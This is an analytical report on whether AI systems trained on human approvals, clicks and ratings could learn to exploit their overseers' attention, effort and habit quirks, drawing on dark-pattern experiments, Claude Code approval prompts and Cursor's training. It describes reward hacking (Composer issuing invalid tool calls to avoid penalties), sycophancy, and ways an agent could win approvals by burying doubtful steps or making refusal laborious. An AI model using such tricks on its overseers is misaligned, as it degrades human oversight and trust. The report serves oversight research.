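# Could AI systems learn to exploit the perceptual and motor quirks of their human overseers?

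## The question and its terms

Companies train and supervise AI systems largely by recording how people respond to them. A person picks the better of two answers, presses a thumbs-up or lets a program delete a file, and software stores the response and acts on it. The response depends on what the person wants, but also on how people see, how they move their hands and what they do out of routine. Web designers have long exploited these quirks to get purchases and consents that customers did not mean to give. An AI system that learns from human responses might learn to exploit its overseers' quirks in the same way, without anyone having planned it.

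An approval prompt is a screen on which an AI agent asks a person for permission to act. An agent is an AI system that carries out work in many steps, running commands and editing files as it goes. Documentation from the AI company Anthropic shows an example from its programming agent, Claude Code. Under the title "Bash command", the screen shows a description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself (`npm test`), and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The developer can answer yes; yes, with no further questions about commands of this kind; yes, with a switch to "auto mode", in which an automated check reviews actions in the developer's place; or no.

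If the developer answers yes, she may have read the command, recognised it as harmless and decided to allow it, or she may have approved it by mistake. Until version 2.1.235 of Claude Code, pressing Shift+Tab while typing a comment on a proposed file edit approved the action for the rest of the session and discarded the comment, even if the comment was an objection.

Or she may have answered from habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the agent's plans. The company interprets the gap as a sign that many people click through prompts by reflex. That is plausible, but the two numbers alone don't prove it, because most prompts concern safe, routine commands that a careful reader would also approve, and a plan offers more to disagree with. The program receives the same "yes" whether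 the user decided to approve, slipped or answered from habit.

### Dark patterns

Harry Brignull, a user-experience designer with a doctorate in cognitive science, coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010, when he founded the website now named Deceptive Patterns, according to the site's page *Dr Harry Brignull*. He first defined a dark pattern as an interface "carefully crafted to trick users into doing things", such as buying insurance with another purchase. Deceptive Patterns' *Diving into the world of deception*, a chapter of his book, shows an example from the same year, a sign-up form for *Wired* magazine with four rows of tick boxes. A tick in the first row asked for marketing messages, a tick in the second refused them, and the last two rows repeated this pattern, so a reader who skimmed was likely to get at least one row wrong.

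The legal scholars Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, define dark patterns as interfaces whose designers "knowingly confuse users", make it hard for them to express their actual preferences, or manipulate them into particular actions. In their experiment, people shown even mild dark patterns were more than twice as likely as a control group to stay enrolled in an identity-theft protection plan.

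Both definitions require a designer who intends the effect, but when a system learns a trick, nobody may have designed it. Existing definitions disagree about whether intent is necessary. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021) compared 19 definitions from scholars, regulators and legislators. Eight required the designer's intent, and another eight didn't mention the designer's role. The European Union's Digital Services Act covers practices that distort people's choices "either on purpose or in effect". Defining the term by effect suits learning systems better, so this report uses "dark pattern" to mean an interface design that gets people to do something they did not intend, or would not choose if the choice were clear. Intent may matter less than it seems even among human designers, because a firm can adopt a dark pattern without knowing why it works. Luguri and Strahilevitz presume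 that dark patterns spread because firms run A/B tests, showing different versions of a page to different customers, and find that the versions with dark patterns make the most money.

One common type, obstruction, makes one option take more effort than another. A cookie notice does this when it puts "accept" on its front page and "reject" behind an extra click. Obstruction changes only the presentation of the options. Presentation here means everything about how a request or an answer reaches a person apart from its content: layout, order, size, length, formatting, timing and the number of steps. Timing is easy to overlook. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which covers training language models, remarks that a user can think a model less intelligent if it replies too fast, and that researchers have studied such interface effects very little.

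### Clicks, approvals and ratings

In this report, an overseer is a person whose response decides what an AI system may do or how developers train it. An oversight signal is the recorded response, which can be a click (or an equivalent keystroke), an approval or a rating. Each enters the system by a different route.

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, trains directly on keystrokes. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward: 0.75 points when the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the programmer rejects it, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing a suggestion earns on average

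0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best by speaking up only when p exceeds 25 percent. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a rate 28 percent higher. Probably the suggestions were simply better. But p is the chance that a hand presses a key, and the formula would reward anything else that raised it just as well.

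Human ratings usually shape a model indirectly, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the basic recipe Lambert describes, developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. They show people pairs of answers to the same question and record which one each person prefers. They use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, that predicts human preferences and gives any answer a numerical score. The language model then writes many new answers, most of which no person sees. The reward model scores them in the overseer's place, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely.

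The usual way to fit a reward model assumes that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and an answer with a one-point lead has about a 73 percent chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible, by minimising −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) for each pair. This expression includes neither the reason for a choice nor the strength of the preference. If raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 60 percent of the time, the best-fitting scores put the longer answer about 0.4 points ahead (the natural logarithm of 60/40), and the language model can then score higher by writing longer answers. Some early projects let raters mark the strength of a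 preference on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that developers still reduced the mark to a binary choice before training, so a weak preference counted as much as a strong one.

An approval differs from both because it takes effect immediately. When Claude wants to run a command, the surrounding program checks it first against rules that forbid commands, then rules that require asking the overseer, then rules that permit commands. Most commands that only read files run without a prompt. In manual mode, the program asks the overseer about any command that could change something and that no rule settles. Anthropic stresses that the program, not the model, enforces these rules, so no instruction to the model can expand what it is allowed to do. When the program asks, the command runs only if the overseer approves it with a keystroke. If the overseer chooses "don't ask again" for a shell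 command, that keystroke also saves a rule that applies to future sessions anywhere in the same code repository.

Prompts of this kind are becoming less common. Since August 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's paid plans start in auto mode by default. Claude Code goes back to asking the user when the automated check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

### Attending, understanding, acting

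Breaking a response into steps helps show where it can differ from what the person decided. A team of security researchers did this for clickjacking, an attack in which a hostile web page gets a visitor to click on something that belongs to another site. In the classic version, the attacker lays a transparent "Like" or "Pay" button over an innocent one, such as "skip ad". The site that owns the hidden button receives what looks like an ordinary click from a willing user. A proposed web standard would have let such clicks through only if the button had been fully visible for a minimum time.

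In *Clickjacking Revisited*, Akhawe, He and colleagues objected that people may not notice a visible button. In their model, a person attends to something on the screen, understands what it means, and then acts. They call the model simple, "crude, almost", and claim only that it suffices for their purpose. It led them to five attacks that met the proposed standard but still collected clicks users didn't intend.

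Attention fails when important information is faint, small or off to one side. Deceptive Patterns' *Exploiting perceptual vulnerabilities* describes the 2019 sign-up page of TurboTax, a tax program. The company used small, pale print beneath the "Create Account" button to tell users that by clicking they accepted the terms of service, which took away their right to sue the company in court. Over four months, fewer than 0.55 percent of users opened the links in that text. Few people read terms of service in any typeface, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of the pale print, but a federal judge found that a reasonable consumer would be less likely to notice it. People also attend less and less to something that keeps appearing, which psychologists call habituation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for this loss of attention in developers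 who click "approve" all day.

People can misunderstand something even when they are paying attention to it. The readers of the *Wired* form saw the boxes but mistook what a tick meant. Visual illusions also count as failures of understanding, since a person can stare at a moving object and still misjudge where it is.

One motor quirk, according to Akhawe and colleagues, is that people often act first and process the scene afterwards, particularly in a practised sequence of movements, and can't easily stop a movement once they have begun it. Software designers tend to assume that a user who acts has already taken in the scene. The old Shift+Tab behaviour in Claude Code is a milder, related case, in which the developer knew what she wanted but her fingers did something else.

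These are low-level quirks, meaning regular features of human perception, movement or habit that change a response without changing what the person wants. The boundary is blurred in places. Brignull's model, in Deceptive Patterns' *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making*, also begins with perception and then comprehension, but it has judgement where the security researchers' model has movement. His wider list of design strategies, in Deceptive Patterns' *Exploitative strategies*, also covers cognitive biases, guilt and addiction. A pre-ticked box falls somewhere between, because some people leave it ticked to avoid the effort of unticking it, which is a low-level quirk, while others leave it because they believe the tick is a recommendation.

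### Quirks and persuasion

Sycophancy, a much better-known problem, works through people's beliefs. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and that this reward, together with other changes, had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The case shows that human feedback can make a deployed model behave worse, but it doesn't show a model exploiting a low-level quirk, because a user who enjoys praise and rewards it has seen the answer, understood it and pressed the button she meant to press.

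Persuasion and false statements also work by changing what the overseer thinks. A rough way to distinguish them from the exploitation of quirks is to keep the content fixed and change only the presentation. If the same proposal gets more approvals when "reject" is harder to find, the difference had little to do with the overseer's opinion of the proposal. The test is harder to apply in some cases. A longer answer, for example, may win because it looks thorough or because it contains more, and experimenters have to work to separate the two explanations. The distinction is still useful in practice. Lambert lists sycophancy alongside biases toward long answers, certain formatting and strong openings, and judges that the length and formatting biases are the easier ones to detect and correct during training.

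### What exploitation would take

An AI system can learn to exploit a quirk only if people have the quirk, the system controls something that can trigger it, and the oversight signal rewards triggering it.

Systems differ most in how much they control what the overseer sees. The clickjacking attacker controlled the whole page around the target button and could draw a false mouse pointer on it. A language model that produces only text cannot do that, no matter how easily false pointers fool people. In Claude Code, the program, not the model, lays out the prompt and orders the four options. But the model writes the commands and can split a job into many or few, so it has some influence over how much the developer must read and how often. A chatbot whose answers go to raters controls far more of what they see, including the length, the headings and the opening line.

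An overseer's response can lead to reward in two ways. Developers may train on the response itself, as Cursor does with the Tab key. Or they may train an agent to finish tasks, some of which it can finish only if the overseer answers "yes" to a prompt. That "yes" then helps the agent earn reward even if developers never train on it directly.

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, learned to exploit a flaw in its training that involved no human weakness. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes training the agent on its users' responses. The developers discarded every example in which the agent issued an invalid tool call, that is, a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not count against it. The exploit was possible because the data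 collection had a gap, the agent could trigger it, and doing so spared it a penalty. The developers closed the gap by counting invalid calls as failures. An AI system could exploit an overseer's inattention in the same way, but developers could not remove that inattention by changing the code.

The Cursor team is fairly optimistic about training on real users. They argue that cheating goes unnoticed on a benchmark, but people trying to get work done are less forgiving, so each attempt to game the reward becomes something like a bug report. That seems right for failures that users notice, but a developer who approves a command without reading it won't know of any problem to report, at least until something breaks.

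## What experiments on dark patterns have measured

Most experiments on dark patterns keep an offer the same, vary how it is presented and count how many people accept it. Their subjects are shoppers and people browsing the web, so the results apply to the overseers of AI systems only by analogy. But the experiments do measure how large the effects are, and some tricks are much stronger than others.

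### The catalogue

Studies of consent notices commonly classify dark patterns using a taxonomy that Gray and colleagues built in 2018 from a hand-collected set of websites. *Cookiescanner* (2023), a paper on detecting such notices automatically, summarises the taxonomy's five strategies. Nagging pulls people away from what they came to do. Obstruction makes a process harder. Sneaking hides information. Interface interference makes some elements of a page prominent and others hard to see. Forced action makes people do one thing, such as opening an account, before they can do another.

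These categories describe what a designer does, and designs in a single category can exploit different human weaknesses. When a site moves "reject" to a second screen, one visitor decides the extra click isn't worth her time, and another never learns that the option exists.

California has regulated dark patterns, and Lior Strahilevitz, who helped draft the rules, is now studying their effect with colleagues. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, they have found that the rules work, but also that companies are inventing dark patterns the regulators did not anticipate. A learning system would have even less reason than a company to limit itself to known patterns.

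Dark patterns are much more common in consent notices than on shopping sites. The Regulatory Review's *Dark Patterns Cannot Stay in the Dark* (2022) reports that Mathur and colleagues crawled about 11,000 shopping sites and found dark patterns on 11.1 percent of them, or roughly 1,200, with popular sites more likely to use them. Nouwens and colleagues examined consent notices from the leading suppliers on the 10,000 most popular sites in the UK. *Cookiescanner* reports their finding that 50.1 percent of the notices had no "reject all" button, and that 74.3 percent of the buttons that did exist appeared only after a further click. About one notice in eight therefore let users refuse without a further click to find the button.

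*Circumvention by design* (2020), a study of cookie notices on news sites, cites counts by Matte and colleagues, who found 141 websites that registered consent before the visitor had chosen anything and 27 that stored consent after the visitor had explicitly refused. These practices exploit no human weakness, unlike the pre-selected options found on another 236 sites.

### The identity-theft experiments

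Dark patterns probably work, since so many firms use them, but Luguri and Strahilevitz point out that popularity isn't proof. They tested whether the patterns work in experiments with large samples weighted to resemble the US adult population. In the first experiment, participants spent ten minutes answering questions about themselves and their attitudes to privacy. They then read that an algorithm had detected a "heightened concern" about privacy, that the researchers had identified them, and that they now had a data protection plan, free at first and then billed monthly. The story was false, and the researchers told them so at the end.

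The three groups differed in the steps needed to decline the plan. The control group saw no dark patterns. In the mild condition, the first screen offered a pre-ticked box marked "Accept and Continue (Recommended)" and, below it, "Other options". Participants who chose "Other options" reached a second screen, where declining meant selecting "I do not wish to protect my data or credit history". The aggressive condition began with the same two screens. Participants who still declined then had to get through up to three screens of information with ten-second countdowns, followed by a last prompt where answering "No, cancel" counted as accepting the plan.

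| | Control | Mild | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the plan | 11% | 26% | 42% |
| Accepted, counting dropouts as refusals | 11% | 25% | 37% |
| Left the survey | n/a | 1.5% | 11.1% |
| Expressed anger | 5.7% | 6.1% | 12.8% |
| Felt free to refuse (7 = perfectly free) | 6.2 | 5.8 | 4.7 |

The second row matters because the aggressive version drove away one person in nine, and those people were presumably not persuaded. Even by the second row's stricter count, the aggressive version more than tripled acceptance.

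The mild condition is more worrying, though, for anyone who relies on complaints to catch manipulation, because anger hardly changed. The dark patterns worsened the mood only of people who declined the plan, while those who accepted felt no worse than acceptors in the control group. The Cursor team's hope that users will expose attempts to game the reward depends on an annoyance that the people caught by this design didn't feel.

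The first experiment could not separate the effects of individual tricks, because its mild condition combined a preselected answer, a recommendation, an extra screen and a guilt-inducing way to refuse. In a second experiment, with 3,777 people, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested four forms of the choice: a plain "Accept" or "Decline", a "recommended" label, a preselected "Accept", and obstruction. They independently varied the content across five versions, including a neutral offer, one that put the price in small grey print at the foot of the page, and one that said there were only "three trial memberships left". They report that the patterns differed substantially in strength.

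The most telling result came from a trick question. After people had made their choice, the researchers asked half of them, "Would you prefer not to decline this free data protection and credit history monitoring?" Someone who didn't want the plan had to answer "no". A third (33.4 percent) answered "yes", but only half of these later said they had accepted the program. The others, about one in six of all the people asked, had signed up without realising it. Most experiments can show only that more people said yes, not whether the design changed their minds. In this one, people's own accounts showed that many of the recorded acceptances were mistakes.

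Some of these designs worked in the experiment without any false statements. In their legal analysis, Luguri and Strahilevitz classify obstruction and nagging as patterns that rarely or never involve fraud, whereas false scarcity usually does. A monitor that checked an AI system's statements for accuracy would therefore miss the extra screen, though it would catch the invented shortage of memberships.

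### Consent banners

Cookie banners suit this kind of research because they offer a simple choice and enormous numbers of people see them. They also resemble approval prompts, because both interrupt a person who is trying to do something else.

The early studies differ greatly in scale. Nouwens and colleagues followed their survey of UK websites with an experiment on 40 people. *Automated detection of dark patterns in cookie banners* (2022) reports that acceptance rose by about 22 percent when opting out took at least two clicks, but doesn't say whether that means percentage points. With so few participants, the exact number is unreliable either way. Utz and colleagues, in *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), ran three experiments on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website, varying the notice's position, the type of choice it offered and its wording.

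Later papers describe that German result differently. *Automated detection of dark patterns in cookie banners* cites it as finding that design had a very pronounced effect on whether visitors interacted with the notice and what they chose. *Designing Consent*, a field experiment by Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), cites the same study as finding that making one button more salient had minimal effect. Both descriptions can be right, because Utz and colleagues varied much more than the look of the buttons. The two descriptions suggest that "design" covers too many kinds of change to have a single effect size.

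Farronato and colleagues set out to measure the parts separately during real browsing. They recruited American adults to install a Chrome extension that put the researchers' own cookie banner on the websites they visited. Where it could, the extension passed each choice on to the site, so that refusals took effect. It picked one of six designs at random whenever a participant reached a new site. Each person therefore saw several designs, so the comparison doesn't depend on different groups having similar attitudes to privacy. The final sample had 563 people.

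The study had two phases. In the first, participants visited 20 assigned sites. In the second, they browsed as usual for a week, and the extension showed its banner on some of the new sites they visited. The neutral banner listed "Cookie settings", "Accept all" and "Reject all" in that order. Two other designs each removed one answer from the banner, so participants had to open the settings to choose it. Two more changed only the order of the options. The last put "accept" on top and greyed out the alternatives. Participants could also close any banner with an X.

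The table gives the share of each response to the neutral banner, then the change in percentage points that each design produced. "n.s." marks a change too small to distinguish from chance.

| Banner | Accept, assigned visits | Reject, assigned visits | Accept, own browsing | Reject, own browsing | Close, own browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (share of visits) | 65% | 24% | 61% | 14% | 22% |
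| "Reject" behind settings | +8.3 | −17.8 | +5.4 | −9.4 | +1.9 (n.s.) |
| "Accept" behind settings | −46.4 | +19.3 | −42.7 | +8.6 | +30.2 |
| "Accept" on top | +2.0 (n.s.) | −0.7 (n.s.) | +3.8 | −0.1 (n.s.) | −4.1 |
| "Reject" on top | +0.3 (n.s.) | +1.4 (n.s.) | +0.4 (n.s.) | +2.0 | −2.3 |
| "Accept" on top, others grey | +3.5 | −1.7 (n.s.) | +3.1 | −1.6 (n.s.) | −2.0 |

Hiding the "reject" option cut refusals by 17.8 percentage points on assigned visits and 9.4 points in ordinary browsing. These are relative reductions of about three-quarters and two-thirds, respectively. The introduction to the October 2025 version gives the figures as "17.8%" and "9.4%", which a reader could take for relative changes. The results tables show that they are percentage points, and the revised paper, Lin (2026), in *Designing Consent*, corrects the wording.

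Going through the settings added only about four seconds to a decision that took people five to seven seconds on the neutral banner. When the researchers hid "accept" instead, acceptance on assigned visits fell from 65 percent to about 19 percent, which shows that the extra click deters people from choosing whichever option is behind it.

The order and colour of the buttons made much less difference. Moving "accept" to the top raised acceptance by 3.8 points in ordinary browsing, and greying out the other buttons had no measurable further effect.

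The banner that hid "reject" also had "accept" at the top, but in an appendix the researchers separate the two changes. In ordinary browsing, hiding "reject" by itself still reduced refusals by 9.3 points but increased acceptances by only 1.7 points, which could be chance. Most of the lost refusals became closed windows, which rose by 6 points. Obstruction therefore prevented many refusals but did little to increase approvals, at least among people with other things on their minds.

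Whether that helps the obstructing party depends on what the software does when nobody answers. American websites normally treat a closed banner as permission to collect data, but 52.2 percent of participants thought that closing it rejected cookies, and only 21.7 percent thought that it accepted them. Such a website therefore gets the same permission from a user who gives up on refusing and closes the banner as from one who accepts. An AI agent whose approval prompt treats silence as refusal would gain much less from making "no" hard to find.

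#### What a click is worth

Farronato and colleagues also fitted a model of choice to their data. It is the many-option version of the formula that reward models use. Each option k has a value u_k, and

P(k) = e^(u_k) / (e^(u_1) + e^(u_2) + …),

where the sum runs over all the options. Moving an option into the settings subtracts a click cost from its value. The model sorts people into three types, with estimated click costs of 1.7, 2.7 and 2.9. To see how large these are, take two options that a person likes equally and put one of them behind the extra click. A cost of 1.7 sends about 84 percent of choices to the easier option, and a cost of 2.9 sends about 95 percent. If developers fitted a reward model to such choices without recording which option took more effort, the easier one would appear to be better by 1.7 to 2.9 points.

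The group that most disliked tracking, 18 percent of users, valued accepting cookies almost 5 points below rejecting them. Having to click lowered an option's value by 2.7 points, which was not enough to make accepting the better option for this group. The largest group, 45 percent of users, valued accepting 2.7 points above rejecting, and a single click, which lowered an option's value by 2.9 points for them, was enough to outweigh that preference. Obstruction seems to work mainly on people who don't care very much, and overseers don't care very much about many requests.

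In the model, the whole effect comes from the effort of clicking, but some of it may come from people who never guessed that "Cookie settings" contained a way to refuse. Participants saw about forty banners each on average, in varying designs, so they had chances to learn this. Still, the experiment can't fully separate people who were reluctant to click from people who didn't know they could refuse.

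#### More frequent banners

During the week of ordinary browsing, the researchers also varied how often people saw a banner. One group saw one at most every ten minutes, and the other at most every hour. The first group saw banners on 53 percent of the sites they visited, and the second on 30 percent. The first group accepted cookies 0.9 points more often and closed the banner 0.3 points less often, but both differences were well within chance.

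Farronato and colleagues call this null result precise because the data rule out effects of more than about seven points. But seven points is nearly twice the effect of moving "accept" to the top, so the study could have missed a fatigue effect as large as that one. They also caution that 30 and 53 percent may be too close together to reveal fatigue.

Participants closed banners more often as the week went on, by nearly two points a day. A within-participant analysis also found that the more banners people had already seen, the more they closed and the less they accepted. These comparisons over time were not randomised, however, and the researchers think the most likely explanation is that participants lost interest in the study. The experiment is evidence against a large, quick effect of moderately more frequent requests, but it provides little evidence about developers who answer an agent's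 prompts all day.

### People who try to resist

Matthew Kugler, Strahilevitz, Marshini Chetty and Chirag Mahapatra tested whether people see through the tricks when they care about the choice, since cookie choices may simply bore them. They asked more than 1,700 people to try out an imitation streaming service with real film titles and artwork. Signing up involved six privacy choices. The researchers told half the participants to choose as they normally would and the other half to make the most privacy-protective choice every time.

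Some people saw a sign-up process without dark patterns. Others saw versions that made important information less visible, preselected the less private option, required extra clicks for privacy, or asked people to reconsider after they refused. The dark patterns worked in both halves of the sample, according to the University of Chicago Law School. *Designed to Deceive*, from the University of Chicago Department of Computer Science, adds that having the privacy goal gave some protection but the patterns remained highly effective.

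This experiment is probably the closest that consumer research comes to an overseer's situation. Like the people with the privacy goal, a rater or a developer has instructions about what to look for, and the right answer isn't a matter of taste. If someone told to maximise privacy shares more because of the layout, her preferences can't explain it. However, the experiment did not warn participants that the interface itself might work against them, and warnings may help. *Automated detection of dark patterns in cookie banners* describes a study by Di Geronimo and colleagues in which most people failed to recognise the dark patterns in mobile apps, which the researchers called "dark pattern-blindness", but did better once they knew that there might be some. Recognising a pattern isn't always enough to resist it, though, because a user obstructed by an extra screen can know exactly what it is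 for and still not bother with it.

Evidence on whether less educated people are more vulnerable is mixed. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's second experiment, dark patterns raised acceptance from 7.2 to 17.8 percent among people with at most a high school diploma, and from 17.8 to 22 percent among people with a university degree. The increase in percentage points was about two and a half times as large in the less educated group. In the first experiment, however, aggressive dark patterns raised acceptance across education levels, and education made a significant difference only in the mild condition once the researchers controlled for income and other characteristics.

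### From consumers to overseers

Experiments on consumers could overstate the danger to AI oversight because participants have so little at stake. Rejecting cookies brings no visible benefit, and many laboratory tasks involve no money. *Dark patterns in online shopping* (Sin, Harris and colleagues, 2022) found that every dark pattern it tested made people more inclined to buy on impulse, but they were considering a hypothetical purchase of a single product, so they had little reason to hold back.

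Luguri and Strahilevitz tested the effect of stakes by pricing the plan at either $8.99 or $38.99 a month. At the lower price 19.8 percent accepted, and at the higher price 17.3 percent, a difference that could be chance. But the first month was free in both cases, and 73.7 percent of participants said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel after it, so they may have felt that the price would never apply to them. The result therefore supports only the claim that higher stakes don't make people much more careful when the consequences come later and they expect to be able to undo the decision. Overseers probably feel the same way about many approvals of an agent's actions, though not about a command that visibly threatens to delete a database.

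Dark patterns have had financial consequences outside the laboratory. A lawsuit claimed that Amazon had deceptively enrolled millions of people in Prime and made cancellation complicated. Amazon agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement, including $1.5 billion in customer refunds, according to the University of Chicago Department of Computer Science.

Apart from low stakes, artificial settings may also distort results. The browser experiment offers some evidence on this because it covered both assigned visits and ordinary browsing. On assigned visits, where people knew they were taking part in a task, button order made no detectable difference. It mattered only in ordinary browsing, when their attention was elsewhere. Obstruction removed most refusals in both phases. An experiment that asks people to concentrate may therefore underestimate tricks that depend on inattention, while measuring the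 effect of extra effort fairly well. By the same reasoning, I would not expect button colour to have much effect on a paid rater whose whole job is to choose, but an extra step before "neither answer is acceptable" might have one.

Overseers also get more practice than consumers. Participants in these experiments typically made one choice or a few dozen, whereas a professional rater makes the same kind of choice over and over. The rater therefore has time to learn an interface's tricks, but also to stop looking closely, and none of the consumer experiments shows which effect is stronger. The browser study's participants were also not a random sample of the public, since they had agreed to let researchers record their browsing. Lin addresses that concern with a follow-up survey, which found similar attitudes to privacy and to consent designs among the original participants, a separate American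 sample and a European one. That supports applying the results to other web users, but not necessarily to people who evaluate AI systems for a living.

### Sorting the patterns by weakness

Gray's categories suit a regulator, who wants to know what a firm did. Sorting the patterns by the human weakness each one uses, and by what a system would have to control, is more useful for judging what an AI system could copy. A system that only writes text can already ask confusing or guilt-inducing questions. It can also make objecting laborious, for instance by burying one doubtful step in a long plan that the overseer must accept or reject as a whole. Emotional patterns are closer to persuasion, because guilt or a false shortage may change what a person wants at that moment.

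| Weakness | Dark patterns that use it | What the experiments measured | What an AI system would have to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Small grey print; favourable button order; greyed-out alternatives | "Accept" on top: up to 3.8 points more acceptances; grey buttons added nothing measurable | The layout of the screen, or the order and emphasis of points within its own text |
| Reading | Double negatives; misleading labels | Half of the people who said yes to a double negative did not report having accepted | The wording of the request or of the description of an action |
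| Effort | "Reject" behind an extra click; countdowns | Refusals down 17.8 points on assigned visits and 9.4 in ordinary browsing | The number of steps each answer takes, or how much the overseer must read and write in order to object |
| Movement | Buttons that shift or appear just before a click | Not tested in these consumer studies | The position and timing of buttons on the screen |
| Habit | Frequent requests; asking again after a refusal | No detectable effect of more frequent banners; repeated requests were among the patterns that worked on the streaming site | How often it asks, and whether it may ask again after a "no" |
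| Emotion | Guilt-inducing refusals; false scarcity; claims that others have accepted | Guilt and claims about others did not measurably worsen people's mood | The wording of the request |

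## How optimization can find a human weakness

An AI system can come to exploit human attention without any aim of misleading people. It is enough that developers reward approval and that approval depends partly on presentation. As a simplification, let the chance that an overseer approves a proposal be

P(approve) = q + s,

where q depends on the quality of the proposal and s on its presentation. The training procedure receives a list of approvals and refusals, and nothing in that list separates q from s. Training therefore strengthens whatever tended to come before an approval. When a task is near the limit of what the model can do, q is hard to raise, and s may be the cheaper source of approvals.

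Companies have run a slower version of this process for years in A/B tests, and Luguri and Strahilevitz presume that dark patterns spread this way. Suppose a search engine tests a fainter "Sponsored" label on its advertisements, and clicks go up. The page may look tidier, or people may now mistake advertisements for search results. The test result is the same either way, and the company keeps the fainter label. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 100,000 A/B tests a year at Microsoft alone, so it is hard to imagine that someone works out why each successful change worked.

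A company tests versions that an employee thought of, and somebody can look at the winner before launching it. A language model, by contrast, produces a new variant each time it answers the same question differently. Training then stores the result in billions of numerical parameters, where nobody can look up a rule such as "people skip the last item in a list".

### How fast a trick spreads

The simplest case is a model with one choice, to use a presentation trick or not. It uses the trick with probability

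p = sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)),

where t is a number that training adjusts. At t = 0 the model uses the trick half the time, and a larger t makes the trick more common. Overseers approve a fraction a of the plain proposals and a + d of the proposals with the trick, although the content is identical. Average approval is then a + pd.

Gradient ascent, the standard way to train such a model, repeatedly moves t in the direction that raises average approval, by an amount proportional to the slope. The slope here is

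p(1 − p)d.

It doesn't contain a, so in this model the trick spreads equally fast whether the proposals are good or bad. Each update adds the step size times p(1 − p)d to t. Summing the updates (formally, integrating 1/(p(1 − p)) from t = 0 to t = ln 19) shows that the model needs about

24.8 / (step size × d)

updates to go from using the trick half the time to using it 95 percent of the time. With a step size of 0.1, that is about 2,500 updates for a trick that gains 10 percentage points of approval and about 12,400 for one that gains 2 points. A trick one-fifth as strong takes five times as long.

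An A/B tester faces a steeper cost. Kohavi and colleagues give a standard rule for the number of people each version needs:

n ≈ 16σ²/δ²,

where δ is the smallest difference the test should detect and σ² is the variance of the response. The rule gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual threshold for statistical significance. For a yes-or-no response, σ² is the approval rate times one minus the approval rate. If 55 percent of people approve the plain version, the tester needs about 400 people per version to detect a gain of 10 points, and about 9,900 to detect a gain of 2 points. That is 25 times as many people for an effect one-fifth the size.

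The comparison is a little unfair to the tester, because the update formula uses the exact slope, which a real system has to estimate from individual answers. Over n answers, the trick's total effect on the updates grows in proportion to n and the random noise in proportion to √n, so training also needs about 25 times as many answers before a 2-point trick reliably stands out from luck.

Training has no threshold that a difference must reach before it has an effect. A tester who sees an inconclusive difference of 2 points will often drop the new version, whereas gradient ascent keeps making small changes in whatever direction gets more favourable answers. It also adjusts every feature of the output from the same answers, so nobody has to set up separate tests for length and headings.

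How often the model uses a trick at the start matters even more than the size of the gain, because p(1 − p) is tiny when p is tiny. If the model uses the trick once in 1,000 outputs, it takes about 1,013/(step size × d) updates to reach half the time, about 40 times as many as going from half to 95 percent. A trick that the model never tries earns no reward, so training can't strengthen it. Whether a system finds a weakness therefore depends heavily on what it happens to try and how easily it can try things.

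### Trial and error on live people

Cursor's Tab model learns from the keystrokes of working programmers. Training on live responses is well suited to finding human weaknesses because anything that raises the training signal works on real people. It can also pick up effects that no researcher has described.

The disadvantage of this method is that it takes many people, and many visual tricks may be too weak to find this way. A 2023 marketing study reported that rounded buttons got 55 percent more clicks than square ones, based on 919 visits. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on three commercial websites with between 1.9 and 2.8 million users each. The gains were 0.16, 0.29 and 0.73 percent, and any of them could be due to chance. These are relative gains, so a trick that raised a 55 percent approval rate by 0.73 percent would add 0.4 percentage points, and a tester would need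 roughly 250,000 people per version to detect it. A popular product's users can easily supply that many responses, but a small team of paid raters may never do so.

The rounded buttons also show how a search with too little data goes wrong. Someone who kept the winners of many 900-visit tests would end up with a page full of changes that won by chance. A learning system with few responses and a large step size has the same problem, and some of the "tricks" it learns will do nothing.

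### Search against a model of people

Developers can avoid the cost of live trials by optimizing against a reward model, as in RLHF. Reward models usually predict the choices of paid raters, but researchers at Meta trained one to predict users' heart emoji reactions.

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a reply and choose a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about 0.1 percent of replies get one. By the sample-size rule, detecting even a 28 percent rise from that base takes about 204,000 replies per version, so testing thousands of small variations on users would be impractical. The researchers instead trained a model on a million replies to predict the chance of a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users.

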